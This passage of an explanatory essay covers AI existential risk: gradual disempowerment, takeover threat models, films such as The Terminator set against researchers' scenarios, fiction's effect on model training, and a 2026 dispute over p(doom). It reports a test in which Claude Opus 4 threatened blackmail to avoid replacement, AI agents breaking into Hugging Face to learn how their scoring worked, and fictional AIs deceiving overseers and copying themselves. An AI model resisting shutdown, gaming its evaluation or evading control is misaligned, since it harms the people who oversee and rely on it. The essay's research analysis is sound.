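| Share of annual revenue lost in a month-long general strike | 6.7% | 0.4% |

The spending used to earn the government 6 more than it cost, and now it earns 8 less than it costs. The government can afford schools more easily than ever, and may keep funding them because voters insist or because ministers care about children. But it no longer has a financial reason to fund them, and if it stopped holding fair elections, a strike would hardly hurt it.

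None of this proves that democracy would fail. Norway has earned a fortune from oil and is still a democracy. But it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil, and it still needs Norwegians to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. A government with advanced AI might not need its people for any of these things.

### Why the loss might be permanent

One proposed remedy is to tax AI companies and give everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues include such taxes among their proposals, but warn that redistribution can shift the problem from the economy to the state. People who had already lost their economic influence over the government would now depend on it for money. Regulating AI-made culture would also give the state more power over what its citizens believe. Companies that profit from replacing people would have the money to resist such measures, as the tobacco industry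 did for decades by influencing policy and public attitudes.

A country that refused to automate so much could fall behind economically and militarily. The countries with the strongest economies might then be those whose people had the least power. The paper therefore calls for international coordination, but says nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

Strikes, boycotts and tax revolts work by withholding something that powerful people need. If AI could supply it instead, people who noticed the danger too late would have little to bargain with. Paul Christiano said on the podcast AXRP in 2021 that people could no longer reverse course once they had delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI "employees". Almost everyone doing anything in the world would then be an AI that didn't want to reverse the change, he said, and together the AIs could stop the people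 who did.

Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in extinction, because markets might stop maintaining the supply chains that keep people alive. They quote a 2024 estimate by Andrew Critch, who saw a 50% chance, on top of other risks, that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and go extinct as a result. He thought the handover would most likely happen in the 2030s, and that the last survivors would die in the 2040s.

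The step from powerlessness to extinction is the weakest in the argument. Keeping people alive would take a tiny share of a vast AI economy's resources, as Christiano argued about takeover. But a gradual loss of control might leave no single ruler who could decide to provide them. If thousands of companies and AI systems were competing, each might leave the task to the others. Human survival would then depend on whether any institution could still set resources aside for people and defend them.

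### Christiano's two failures and Kasirzadeh's perfect storm

Christiano had described a gradual loss of control, which he called "going out with a whimper", in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that machine learning would make people much better at pursuing goals they can easily measure than goals they can't. Police might reduce complaints about crime by suppressing them, and companies might raise profits by manipulating their customers. People would correct the worst of this until the system became too complex to understand. Investors would still own shares, but their advisers would manipulate them into thinking their money had made a difference.

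The essay also describes "going out with a bang", in which AI systems that seek influence behave well until society has become too dependent on them to recover if they all fail together. Then, perhaps during a war or a natural disaster, they stop cooperating. Both of Christiano's failures start with people failing to align AI systems with what they intend, whereas gradual disempowerment could happen even if every system followed its instructions.

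Gradual disempowerment might be a short first stage of a takeover rather than an alternative to one. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman complained that the essay left readers thinking no robot armies would ever seize control. Christiano agreed that a robot takeover would follow, perhaps within about a year. He had focused on the earlier period because it was the last chance to prevent doom.

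Shulman thought the halfway stages were unstable. People with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to regain control, and people who had lost the power to do so would go on to lose nearly everything. But he could also imagine a lasting mixed outcome, in which AI systems took over the United States and China while the Japanese kept control of their own AI systems.

Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" risk. A decisive risk is the risk of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, that causes extinction or irreversible decline. An accumulative risk builds through smaller disruptions that weaken society until something triggers an irreversible collapse.

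In the accumulative case, many different AI systems each do limited damage to one part of society. The damage spreads to connected parts, and the problems there worsen the original ones. Society becomes less able to correct itself, so each new shock does more harm than it would have before. Eventually a modest shock is enough to cause an existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which no single emission matters much.

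Her example is a "perfect storm" in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and fabricated videos and propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Nobody knows which information to trust, governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

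This story ends in the collapse of civilisation, unlike one in which AI systems keep everything running smoothly but people have no say. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without wiping out humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites Covid as a local crisis that quickly became global. Covid shows how fast a shock can spread, but it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent, because the world recovered from it.

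### Which of these futures count as catastrophes?

A willing handover of control to AI is permanent disempowerment only if people can't reverse it. An irreversible handover also binds future generations, who never agreed to it. In the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, even people alive at the time never agree to the whole handover, because each manager decides only to automate one department.

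If humanity instead debated the matter for a century and then gave power to AI successors that shared its values, the handover would be an existential catastrophe by Greaves's test only if it destroyed most of the future's expected value. The handover might increase that value. One respondent to the 2026 survey of existential-risk leaders would not call it disempowerment.

People disagree more about whether a comfortable life without influence would be a catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues say that relative disempowerment would be an enormous loss of human potential even if living standards never fell. In an informal online poll in late 2025, effective altruists chose the mildest scenario they would still call doom. The options ranged from a "suffering catastrophe" to a future in which everyone was much better off but less equal. About 80% of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment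 as doom. The organiser did, even if AI took control without bloodshed, governed lightly and made people rapidly better off. The organiser thought the long-term future would still lose much of its value because the AI would stop people settling space.

Twelve people also estimated the probability of a catastrophe with mass deaths, assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives, and their median was 15%. The median for disempowerment without mass deaths was also 15%, though only five to seven people answered that question. Someone who gave both estimates would have a p(doom) of 15% or 30%, depending on whether the definition includes disempowerment without mass deaths. A sample of so few volunteers can't show how common each definition is, but both are clearly in use even among people who think about the subject a lot.

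One participant doubted that the comfortable scenarios were worth defining, arguing that people who are powerless, worthless and in the way "just end up dead". But that is a prediction about what would follow disempowerment. Someone can reject it and still think a comfortable but powerless life would be a catastrophe.

Such a life might also feel pointless. Grey and Segerie describe "ikigai risks", after the Japanese word for a purpose in life, in which people are safe and well off but AI is better than them at everything that used to give their lives meaning. Losing purpose is different from losing influence, since a grandmother with a garden may have plenty of purpose but almost no influence over the world.

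Permanent rule by a few people who command AI is a different case, because humans would still be in charge. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the view that AI could make this possible the "dominance doctrine". On this view, once AI systems can do AI research, even a small lead keeps growing. The leading state or company uses its AI to develop weapons and defences that make its rivals' forces useless, perhaps including their nuclear weapons. It then disarms them, or threatens to, and prevents anyone else from building a competing AI. The doctrine assumes that the leader can control its own AI.

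Rulers in that position wouldn't need the public as taxpayers or soldiers, so the public would lose its leverage, much as in a gradual handover. If the rulers kept power permanently and used it badly, the result would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, though not an AI takeover. But they might not keep it. Amadori and colleagues note that a state that won the race might not stay internally stable. The rulers might also lose power to the AI if they came to rely on it for advice and enforcement. In *What failure looks like*, military leaders give an order and the automated forces ignore it.

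### Would people and institutions adapt?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to stay in control. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay from April 2025, they predict that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI systems and specifying what they should do, much as factory workers came to supervise machines. They argue that people can control a system without approving its every action, by auditing it, monitoring it, limiting its access and having it shut down automatically when something goes wrong.

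Narayanan and Kapoor think markets will encourage companies to keep AI under control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Among self-driving car companies, for example, Waymo has a reputation for safety and has done well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor take job losses, inequality and the concentration of power very seriously, and say their concerns roughly match Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk. But they consider such risks unlikely to be existential.

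If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about future jobs, the argument for gradual disempowerment fails at an early step, because AI would still need people and people would keep their leverage. This is probably the most important disagreement between the two sides. Narayanan and Kapoor base their view partly on the belief that AI won't do much better than people at most real-world tasks, especially when people have AI to help them. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. An AI model has since matched superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, which makes the prediction seem less likely to hold but doesn't refute it.

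Self-driving cars are also a poor guide to gradual disempowerment. When a car crashes, it is clear whom to blame. In gradual disempowerment, people would lose influence to AI that worked well, so customers would have little to complain about. Social media may be a closer comparison, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that market forces there seem to have been insufficient and regulators slow. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, although Kulveit's team expects AI to weaken protections such as soldiers' ability to refuse orders.

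*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, disputes both that advanced AI would spread slowly and that people could rely on control without alignment. Another essay from the Knight Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, favors making society more resilient over imposing extraordinary restrictions on AI. But it acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, so adaptation can't be taken for granted.

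People might also fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both Kulveit's team and Kasirzadeh describe feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that would slow the process. He points to the Luddites, who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and to American screenwriters, whose union demanded rules on AI in 2023. He can imagine societies dividing into "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and a resistance movement of people displaced by it. He also doubts that the loss of control would be global, because the United States, China and the European Union have such different institutions.

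This kind of resistance may work only for a limited time. Screenwriters can put pressure on studios as long as studios need their scripts, and the fear is that studios will stop needing them. Jedlička himself says that the Luddites' direct impact was often short-lived. His point about differences between countries is harder to answer. If one major power kept its people in charge and could defend itself, the loss of control would not be global and might not be permanent. Kulveit's team would reply that competition would wear such a country down, but Shulman, who takes AI takeover very seriously, could imagine one holding out.

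Nobody can prove in advance that a loss of human influence will last forever. Those who warn of it need to show only that recovery would be unlikely, and that people might have no power left to act by the time they had proof.

### Measuring a loss that has no date

*What failure looks like* warns that there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People would be getting richer for a while, and intellectuals could reasonably argue about whether the AI systems' goals were any worse than those of corporate shareholders or corrupt officials. Such a failure doesn't fit the idea of catastrophe as "a single decisive event", a phrase of Ord's that Kasirzadeh quotes. But a loss can be real even if nobody can say when it happened, just as a polluted river can make people ill even if nobody can name the day its water became unsafe to drink.

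Attempts to measure disempowerment are at an early stage. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the shares of GDP that go to human labour and to AI, how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much popular content people create, and how complex laws have become. They report no results for these measures. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control by six characteristics, but marks three of them as "variable". Its flowchart shows only one route, in which AI takes people's jobs and they can no longer afford to survive. It leaves out a future in which everyone has a generous income but no influence.

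The proposed indicators could mislead too. Labour's share of GDP would fall if human shareholders received a larger share, even if AI had no more influence than before. Similarly, AI might write every popular song but only as people asked it to. A more direct test would be whether people can overrule or replace the AI systems they depend on. For example, a government could try running one ministry without AI for a week, while it still has enough experienced staff.

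## "The Terminator" and other films compared with the scenarios researchers describe

The *Terminator* series has an attacker, the American military AI Skynet, and a date, 29 August 1997. A loss of control with neither would be hard to film. In James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984), a soldier from the future explains that people had connected Skynet to everything and trusted it to run their defences, until it came to see all humans as a threat and decided "in a microsecond" to exterminate them. In *Terminator 2* (1991), Congress pays for the system, which goes online on 4 August and takes over decisions about nuclear defence. It learns fast and becomes self-aware 25 days later. When its operators try to shut it down, it fires nuclear missiles at Russia, knowing that Russia will fire back. Three billion people die. Skynet's machines hunt the survivors or put them to forced labour, until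 a human resistance destroys its defence grid in 2029.

Skynet's war kills three billion people, about half of the world's population in 1997 and far above the 10% that forecasters use as the threshold for a global catastrophe. But billions survive and defeat Skynet. If they then rebuild, the war isn't an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's or Ord's definition.

| Story | What happens to people | Do they regain control? | Nearest outcome |
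|---|---|---|---|
| *The Terminator* and *Terminator 2* | About half die in the nuclear war; machines hunt the rest | Yes, after 32 years | Recoverable global catastrophe |
| *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | HAL 9000, a spaceship's computer, kills all but one of the crew | Yes, the survivor disconnects it | None; Earth is unharmed |
| *R.U.R.* (1920), the play that gave us the word "robot" | Artificial workers revolt and kill everyone except one man | No | Human extinction, one death short |
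| *WALL-E* (2008) | People live idly on a starship for 700 years while machines do everything | Yes | Disempowerment that proves not to be permanent |

### Waking up and wanting revenge

Becoming conscious turns Skynet from a piece of equipment into a character, and a film needs characters. Researchers' scenarios don't require a conscious AI. As far as anyone knows, a chess program experiences nothing while it beats its opponent, and an AI that planned well enough could likewise outmanoeuvre people without being conscious. Bostrom worried instead that machines without consciousness might replace us.

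"Self-aware" can also just mean having accurate information about oneself. An AI may be able to work out that it is a program, that developers are testing it and that they can switch it off. Researchers worry about this kind of self-awareness because a system without it could hardly plan to avoid being switched off. It comes in degrees, and developers can test for it without settling whether the system feels anything.

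The films also need a moment when everything changes, such as 29 August 1997, when Skynet becomes self-aware in "Terminator 2". The aims that worry Yudkowsky and Soares would form gradually as training adjusted billions of numbers, and there might be no instant at which the system turned against anyone. Its behaviour could still change suddenly. In Christiano's "bang", AI systems behave well until society depends on them, and then stop cooperating all at once. To the people operating them, that would look much like Skynet's awakening. The difference matters for prevention because researchers have a chance of finding bad aims that exist for months before a system acts on them, but they can't inspect a machine for an awakening that hasn't happened yet.

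Skynet's motive in the first two films is closer to the research than its reputation suggests. It attacks because people threaten it, and Yudkowsky and Soares give a similar reason, among others, for expecting an AI to kill us, which is to stop us from interfering. Skynet's contempt for people comes later, and by *Terminator Genisys* (2015) it is lecturing them about their hypocrisy over peace. Audiences can loathe a villain with a grievance more easily than a factory that overheats the planet as a by-product. Among the researchers' estimates, only Greenblatt's 4% for AIs that actively want to kill people or drastically alter them could include something like malice, and even those AIs need not resent people.

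HAL 9000 better illustrates what researchers have in mind. HAL never seems to dislike the crew, but it kills most of them after learning that they may disconnect it, and calmly explains that the mission is too important to put at risk. The sequel, *2010* (1984), traces the killings to conflicting orders to give the crew accurate information and to hide the purpose of the voyage from them.

Motives in real incidents have been even more mundane and less like Skynet's. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the software that scored their test worked, and only secondarily, if at all, to steal the answers.

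### Robots, and a war that people can win

Most fictional AIs have bodies, usually human ones. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), a report based on four workshops with more than 150 experts, offers several explanations. People take themselves as the model of an intelligent being, and they imagine machines doing human jobs. Film and television also need something to show on screen, and the easiest way to put a machine into a human drama is to have an actor play it.

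An AI in a researcher's scenario would more likely act through computer networks, with money, and through people it had persuaded or paid. Physical machines come in later. The RAND team thought that an AI trying to cause human extinction would need a way to keep running without human maintenance, which presumably means robots. Carl Shulman expected robot armies, and two of Critch and Tsimerman's five stories involve automated forces or robots that dominate the economy. No researcher's scenario requires a metal skeleton covered in human skin, which in the films is a disguise for getting into the survivors' hideouts.

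Of the *Terminator* films, *Terminator 3* (2003) comes closest to current worries about AI. Skynet spreads across the internet disguised as a virus, and the American military then gives it control of the defence computers to remove the virus. The heroes look for Skynet's central computer to blow it up, but there isn't one, because the program runs on ordinary computers all over the world. Skynet deceives its overseers and copies itself, two of the abilities that researchers think would make a misaligned AI hard to stop.

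Of the films' main features, the long war is the least common in researchers' scenarios. According to the Royal Society's report, a story needs conflict, and conflict is dull if one side has no chance. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to lose quickly, perhaps without understanding how. Levin thinks people would fight back but would either win early or be exterminated. In the last of Critch and Tsimerman's stories there is a war, but the AI systems win it with the help of human allies. None of them describes decades of fighting that end in a human victory.

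Skynet has to fight a long war because it is a poor strategist. It attacks less than a month after going online, uses weapons that would wreck much of the electricity supply it runs on, and leaves billions of people alive who now know it is their enemy. Greenblatt expected weaker AIs to kill more readily, and Skynet behaves like a fairly weak AI with few options, whereas a stronger one would have let its operators think everything was fine.

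The films are, however, consistent with one of RAND's findings. Its team found that nuclear war was the least likely of the three dangers it studied to kill everyone. In the films, some people survive Skynet's nuclear attack, and after 32 years Skynet still has not killed them all.

The other alternative to a long war is a slow loss of control, which a film can show by starting when the loss is complete. In *WALL-E*, nobody on the starship remembers making a decision. The autopilot keeps them away from Earth because its original owner, the head of a corporation who died centuries ago, ordered it to. Nobody now on board wants this, and the captain eventually switches the autopilot off by hand. *R.U.R.* combines the two kinds of loss. People hand their work to robots, then their wars, and stop having children, and the robots revolt only after that.

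### Resisting shutdown and running the army

Skynet has few options left when its operators try to switch it off, and its reaction has a real counterpart. In a 2025 test, Anthropic placed its model Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company, where it learned that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In most of the scenarios, the model threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. Fortune (2025) reported that the test left the model only two real options, blackmail or going offline, and that according to Anthropic it generally preferred to protect itself by ethical means. The result therefore doesn't show how often a model would resort to blackmail in ordinary use, but it does show that a model may resist replacement without becoming self-aware as Skynet does.

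Military AI is the other clear overlap, and a little-remembered part of *Terminator 2* may be the film's best forecast. Before Skynet becomes self-aware, its maker becomes the largest supplier of military computers, and unmanned bombers using those computers fly with a perfect record. Congress then passes a bill to fund Skynet. People hand over nuclear defence through a series of decisions that look sensible at the time, because the machines are better at the job. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, companies and governments hand work over to AI for the same reason.

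### Does fiction change what people believe?

Many British newspapers and websites illustrate articles about AI safety with the Terminator. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) notes that intelligent machines in Japanese fiction are more often friends or tools, such as the robot cat Doraemon. The report warns that false fears may draw attention away from existing harms, such as biased automated decisions, and may lead to bad regulation or keep people from using something beneficial. But it summarises what experts said at workshops and contains little measurement of how much films change people's minds.

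*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveys 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and identifies four hopes for AI, each with a matching fear. The hope that AI will give us power over others is matched by the fear that it will turn on us ("uprising"). The hope for a life free of work is matched by the fear of becoming redundant ("obsolescence").

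*Scary Robots*, by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, reports a survey of 1,078 people in the UK about these hopes and fears. 45% were concerned that computers might become more powerful than us, while 7% were excited; 30% thought it likely and 16% unlikely. Slightly more people, 51%, were concerned about obsolescence, and 35% thought it likely. So in this survey, people were at least as worried about the future shown in *WALL-E* as the one in *The Terminator*.

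When the survey asked people to describe AI to a friend, a quarter of the 622 who answered mentioned robots. Only 14 mentioned any work of fiction, and two named *The Terminator*. This is only weak evidence that films don't influence how people think of AI, since a person can pick up the idea of a robot uprising from a film without naming the film.

Experiments are a better way to test whether images from films affect opinions of AI, and they have mostly found small effects. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 1,936 American adults to see pictures of film villains (Skynet's logo, a Terminator and Marvel's Ultron), friendly robots, or Alexa and Siri, or to see no pictures. They also varied the accompanying text, which praised AI, warned that it "could spell the end of humanity", did both or did neither. The pictures alone had no significant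 effect on support for AI, but they made a small difference when combined with the text. On a scale from 0 to 4, support was lowest (2.22) among people who saw the film villains with the warning, and highest (2.70) among those who saw Alexa and Siri with the praise.

Political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young tested the phrase "killer robots" on 1,000 Americans, as they explained for Good Authority. Using it in place of "autonomous weapons" didn't increase opposition to the weapons, and neither did asking people first which science-fiction films they had seen. People who had seen a great many such films were more opposed, and the film questions strengthened their opposition further. But the researchers didn't control how many films people had seen, so they can't say whether the films caused the opposition. By contrast, *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes*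 reports two studies, with 287 participants, in which people who had seen more robot films liked robots more, whether the robots in the films were good or bad.

These experiments measured support for AI, opposition to a weapon and fondness for robots, but none measured belief in a catastrophe or how likely people thought extinction was. They also tested the effect of one more exposure to an image that nearly everybody in America already knew. If *The Terminator* changed how a whole society thinks about AI, it changed the control group too, so showing people a few pictures in a survey would reveal almost nothing about that broader effect.

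For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students of non-technical subjects in Budapest and asked them to imagine a very bad future with AI. Many first pictured *The Terminator*. About a third used a film as shorthand, with answers as brief as "Like the Matrix!" When asked separately what they expected, the students didn't usually treat the films as predictions, but they thought milder versions of the same problems might be real.

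### Does fiction change how AI behaves?

Language models learn from text that includes many stories about hostile AI, and Anthropic believes the blackmail came from these stories. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) revisits the 2025 results, in which models from several companies misbehaved in the same sort of invented dilemma. In a statement quoted by Euronews (2026), Anthropic blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" and said that later versions of Claude never blackmailed anyone in the test. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"*, Anthropic's researchers thought science fiction was the most likely source of the behaviour, and that the best remedy might be more training on fictional stories in which an AI behaves well.

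The remedy's success doesn't prove the diagnosis, just as aspirin curing a headache doesn't show that a lack of aspirin caused it. To find the cause, researchers need to train otherwise similar models on different text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four models from scratch, much smaller than commercial ones, and tested them on thousands of invented situations with two possible actions. One action was always misaligned but tempting, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. For two of the models, about 1% of the training text consisted of millions of artificial documents about AIs in many of the same situations.

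| What the model read | Misaligned choices in situations the added documents covered | Misaligned choices in other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary web text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

What people write about AI clearly affects the choices these models make, but the evidence that frightening stories make them behave worse is weaker. Training on extra documents about misaligned AI raised the rate of misaligned choices by only six percentage points, and not at all in situations the documents hadn't covered. Once all four models had received the same further training in how to behave, the one trained on those documents made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues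 suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier to train away.

They also can't separate the effects of fiction from those of nonfiction. Their filter removed stories about HAL 9000, but it also removed most other discussion of AI, including the technical literature on how AI might deceive people. The documents they added took the form of research papers, news reports and textbook chapters as well as film plots. If text about hostile AI does make models worse, papers that warn about misalignment may contribute as much as films do. The most useful result is probably the last row of the table, because developers can add good examples without finding every bad one.

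### "That's just science fiction"

Critics often say that AI doom is science fiction. In Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, a critic of a 2026 documentary about AI repeats a reviewer's description of Yudkowsky and Soares's book as "unnecessarily dramatic sci-fi" and accuses the two of mistaking speculation for inevitability. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of what people say about AI risk, attributes a related argument to two speakers, who hold that a century of stories about robot takeovers has taught the public to see a takeover as the logical next step. In their view, the fear comes from culture rather than a rational assessment of the danger.

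The fact that something happens in science fiction doesn't show that it can't happen in reality. H. G. Wells wrote about a time machine in 1895 and about atomic bombs in 1914. Someone who dismissed both as a novelist's inventions would have been right about the first and wrong about the second. Wells's description wasn't evidence that the bomb was coming, either. People had to look at the physics to find out which was possible. Dismissing AI risk as science fiction is the kind of first thought that Gowers no longer considers enough. AI may still not kill us, but someone who thinks it won't has to say which step in the opposing argument fails.

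The claim about culture is more reasonable as a claim about evidence. If films would have made people afraid of AI whether or not it was dangerous, then their fear is weak evidence of danger. That is a good reason not to treat an opinion poll as a risk assessment, but it doesn't weaken an argument that anyone can read and check. The experiments also have yet to show that films have such a strong effect.

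A reference to Skynet does not prove that the speaker got the idea from a film. Drezner, in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, points out that there are hardly any real precedents for AI as capable as people, so even experts turn to fictional ones, and he is surprised that they don't do it more often. Critics also use fictional examples. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, thinks the danger of AI getting out of control is a distraction from the harm AI already does, but she explains it by telling readers to think of Skynet or HAL 9000.

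Film writers choose a sudden awakening, a villain who hates us and a war that heroes can win because audiences enjoy them. Their appeal to audiences isn't evidence of what computers will do, so a forecast that depended on any of these features would deserve suspicion. The scenarios from Christiano, Greenblatt and Kulveit's team depend on none of them.

A scenario's resemblance to fiction is normally not evidence about whether it will happen, but training data creates an exception. A story about an AI that resists shutdown can end up in the text from which the next AI learns, whereas Wells's novels couldn't affect whether uranium would explode. If Anthropic is right about the blackmail, such stories make that behaviour slightly more likely. This applies only to what an AI might try, since a model can't learn from a film how to win a war that nobody has fought.

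### Why a detailed story feels likelier than it is

Stories also distort judgement in a way that should trouble people on both sides. Detail makes a future easier to picture, and so easier to believe, but every detail is one more thing that has to come true. For any two events A and B,

p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B, given A),

which can never be greater than p(A). The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who named the conjunction fallacy, showed in 1983 how readily people break this rule. They described a woman called Linda, who was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who had been deeply concerned about discrimination as a philosophy student. They then asked 142 students which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85% chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

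Experts make the same mistake when they forecast. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 professional forecasters. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average answer was 0.14%. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. The invasion made the break more believable by supplying a reason for it. Naming loss of control may have raised estimates in the AI Impacts survey in the same way.

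For the plot of *The Terminator* to happen, a country has to put an AI in charge of its nuclear weapons, the AI has to turn on people and choose nuclear war as its method, and enough people have to survive to fight it for decades. Anyone who finds this more believable than the bare statement that AI will kill half of humanity has committed the conjunction fallacy, the same mistake people make in the Linda problem, because a story that includes that outcome and adds other conditions can't be more likely than the outcome alone.

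A researcher's story shouldn't make anyone more worried simply because it is vivid. Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm" needs mass unemployment, a breakdown of public debate, a huge cyberattack and a spread of wars. Even if each of those had a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be only about 6%, and lower still if they had to happen in 2040. The story of Sable has many more details, as Yudkowsky and Soares admit. Such stories are still useful, because they show that a sequence of events is at least coherent, and a reader can look for the step that wouldn't work.

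Advocates can fairly reply that a low probability for each story doesn't mean a low probability for the ending they share. Suppose there are 30 ways for AI to take over, no two of which could both happen, and each has a 1% chance. A prediction of any particular one would almost certainly be wrong, yet the chance of a takeover would be 30%. But if all 30 require developers to overlook the same misaligned aims, and there is a 5% chance that they will, then the total can't be above 5%, and the separate estimates must have been too high. Arguing about the steps that many stories share is therefore more useful than counting the stories.

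Reassuring forecasts can also depend on several things all happening. For example, an early accident frightens governments, they agree on strict rules, companies obey, and the rules turn out to be the right ones. Each step helps to explain the next, so the sequence sounds sensible, but it is less likely than any one of its steps. People could also come through safely in many other ways, just as a takeover could happen in many other ways.

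Tversky and Kahneman found that people make this mistake less often when they think in counts instead of percentages. In a question about men and heart attacks, 65% of people made it when estimating percentages, but only 25% did when estimating how many of 100 men fitted each description. Somebody estimating the risk from AI could similarly imagine 100 possible futures, count those in which most people die, and then count how many of those begin with a military computer or an escaped model. The second count can't exceed the first, and this is harder to overlook when counting futures than when estimating percentages.

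If people overestimate the likelihood of vivid futures, they probably underestimate the likelihood of futures that are hard to picture. Vicsek and Pinter's students described disasters fluently, but their descriptions of a very good future with AI were brief and abstract, and few could think of a film to help them. The Royal Society's report says one reason such films are scarce is that a world in which nothing goes wrong makes a dull story. A gradual loss of control also makes a dull story. There is no famous image of a ministry whose staff slowly forget how to run it without AI, and people may underestimate the danger for that reason alone.

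## The dispute over p(doom) in September 2026

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave the warning that brought p(doom) to a mass audience in September 2026. He included an outcome, a rough probability and a deadline but, as GDN Online noted, did not spell out how AI would kill everyone.

He was replying to Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old colleague who had just resigned. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He announced his departure on X on the evening of 8 September, and in seven posts accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence. He gave no probability of his own, but wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He also wrote that he had heard executives express fears in private that they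 toned down for the press.

Much of Coxon's argument was about who gets to take the risk. He thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake. People at Anthropic had, in his view, but they believed nobody else would act responsibly and so felt they had to get there first. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that no private company should be taking. He was hopeful that American companies could agree to slow down, but thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models. He considered the companies' safety work inadequate given the pressure on the people doing it, though Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he did not call it fake.

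Hubinger agreed with him within hours. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", he wrote, adding that he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. He considered the risk from present models low, according to Gaydio. He worried that AI would build smarter versions of itself, which he said was happening "faster than we thought".

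The next day Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote of a "meaningful risk" that people would catastrophically and irreversibly lose control of AI in the very near term. He expected AI systems to take over AI research in several months to several years, after which each improvement in the systems would speed up the next. He thought algorithms could improve more within six months than they had in almost a decade. Developers also train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which might teach the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. Christiano did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

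### How the warning spread, and what changed on the way

Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026). Five days later they had 169 million views, 28 times as many as the OpenAI researcher Jan Leike's resignation, according to *I Agree With Jacob*, by the technology blogger paddo (2026). Fortune (2026) wrote that this might be the first AI warning to go truly mainstream. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, and Darren Jones, a former British minister, called for an international treaty. According to paddo, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Amodei also published a plan to continue building AI.

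Not everyone took Hubinger's warning as he intended it. The computer scientist Cal Newport titled his response *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. The subheading of Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* compared the odds to an American football team's chances of reaching the playoffs.

Others suspected a sales pitch. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, and Axios reported that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a communications gaffe or calculated fear marketing. This theory fits Coxon badly, since he was leaving the industry and wanted limits on what both of his former employers were doing. It fits Hubinger a little better, but telling investors that the company has no plan for its most serious problem is unlikely to help sell shares.

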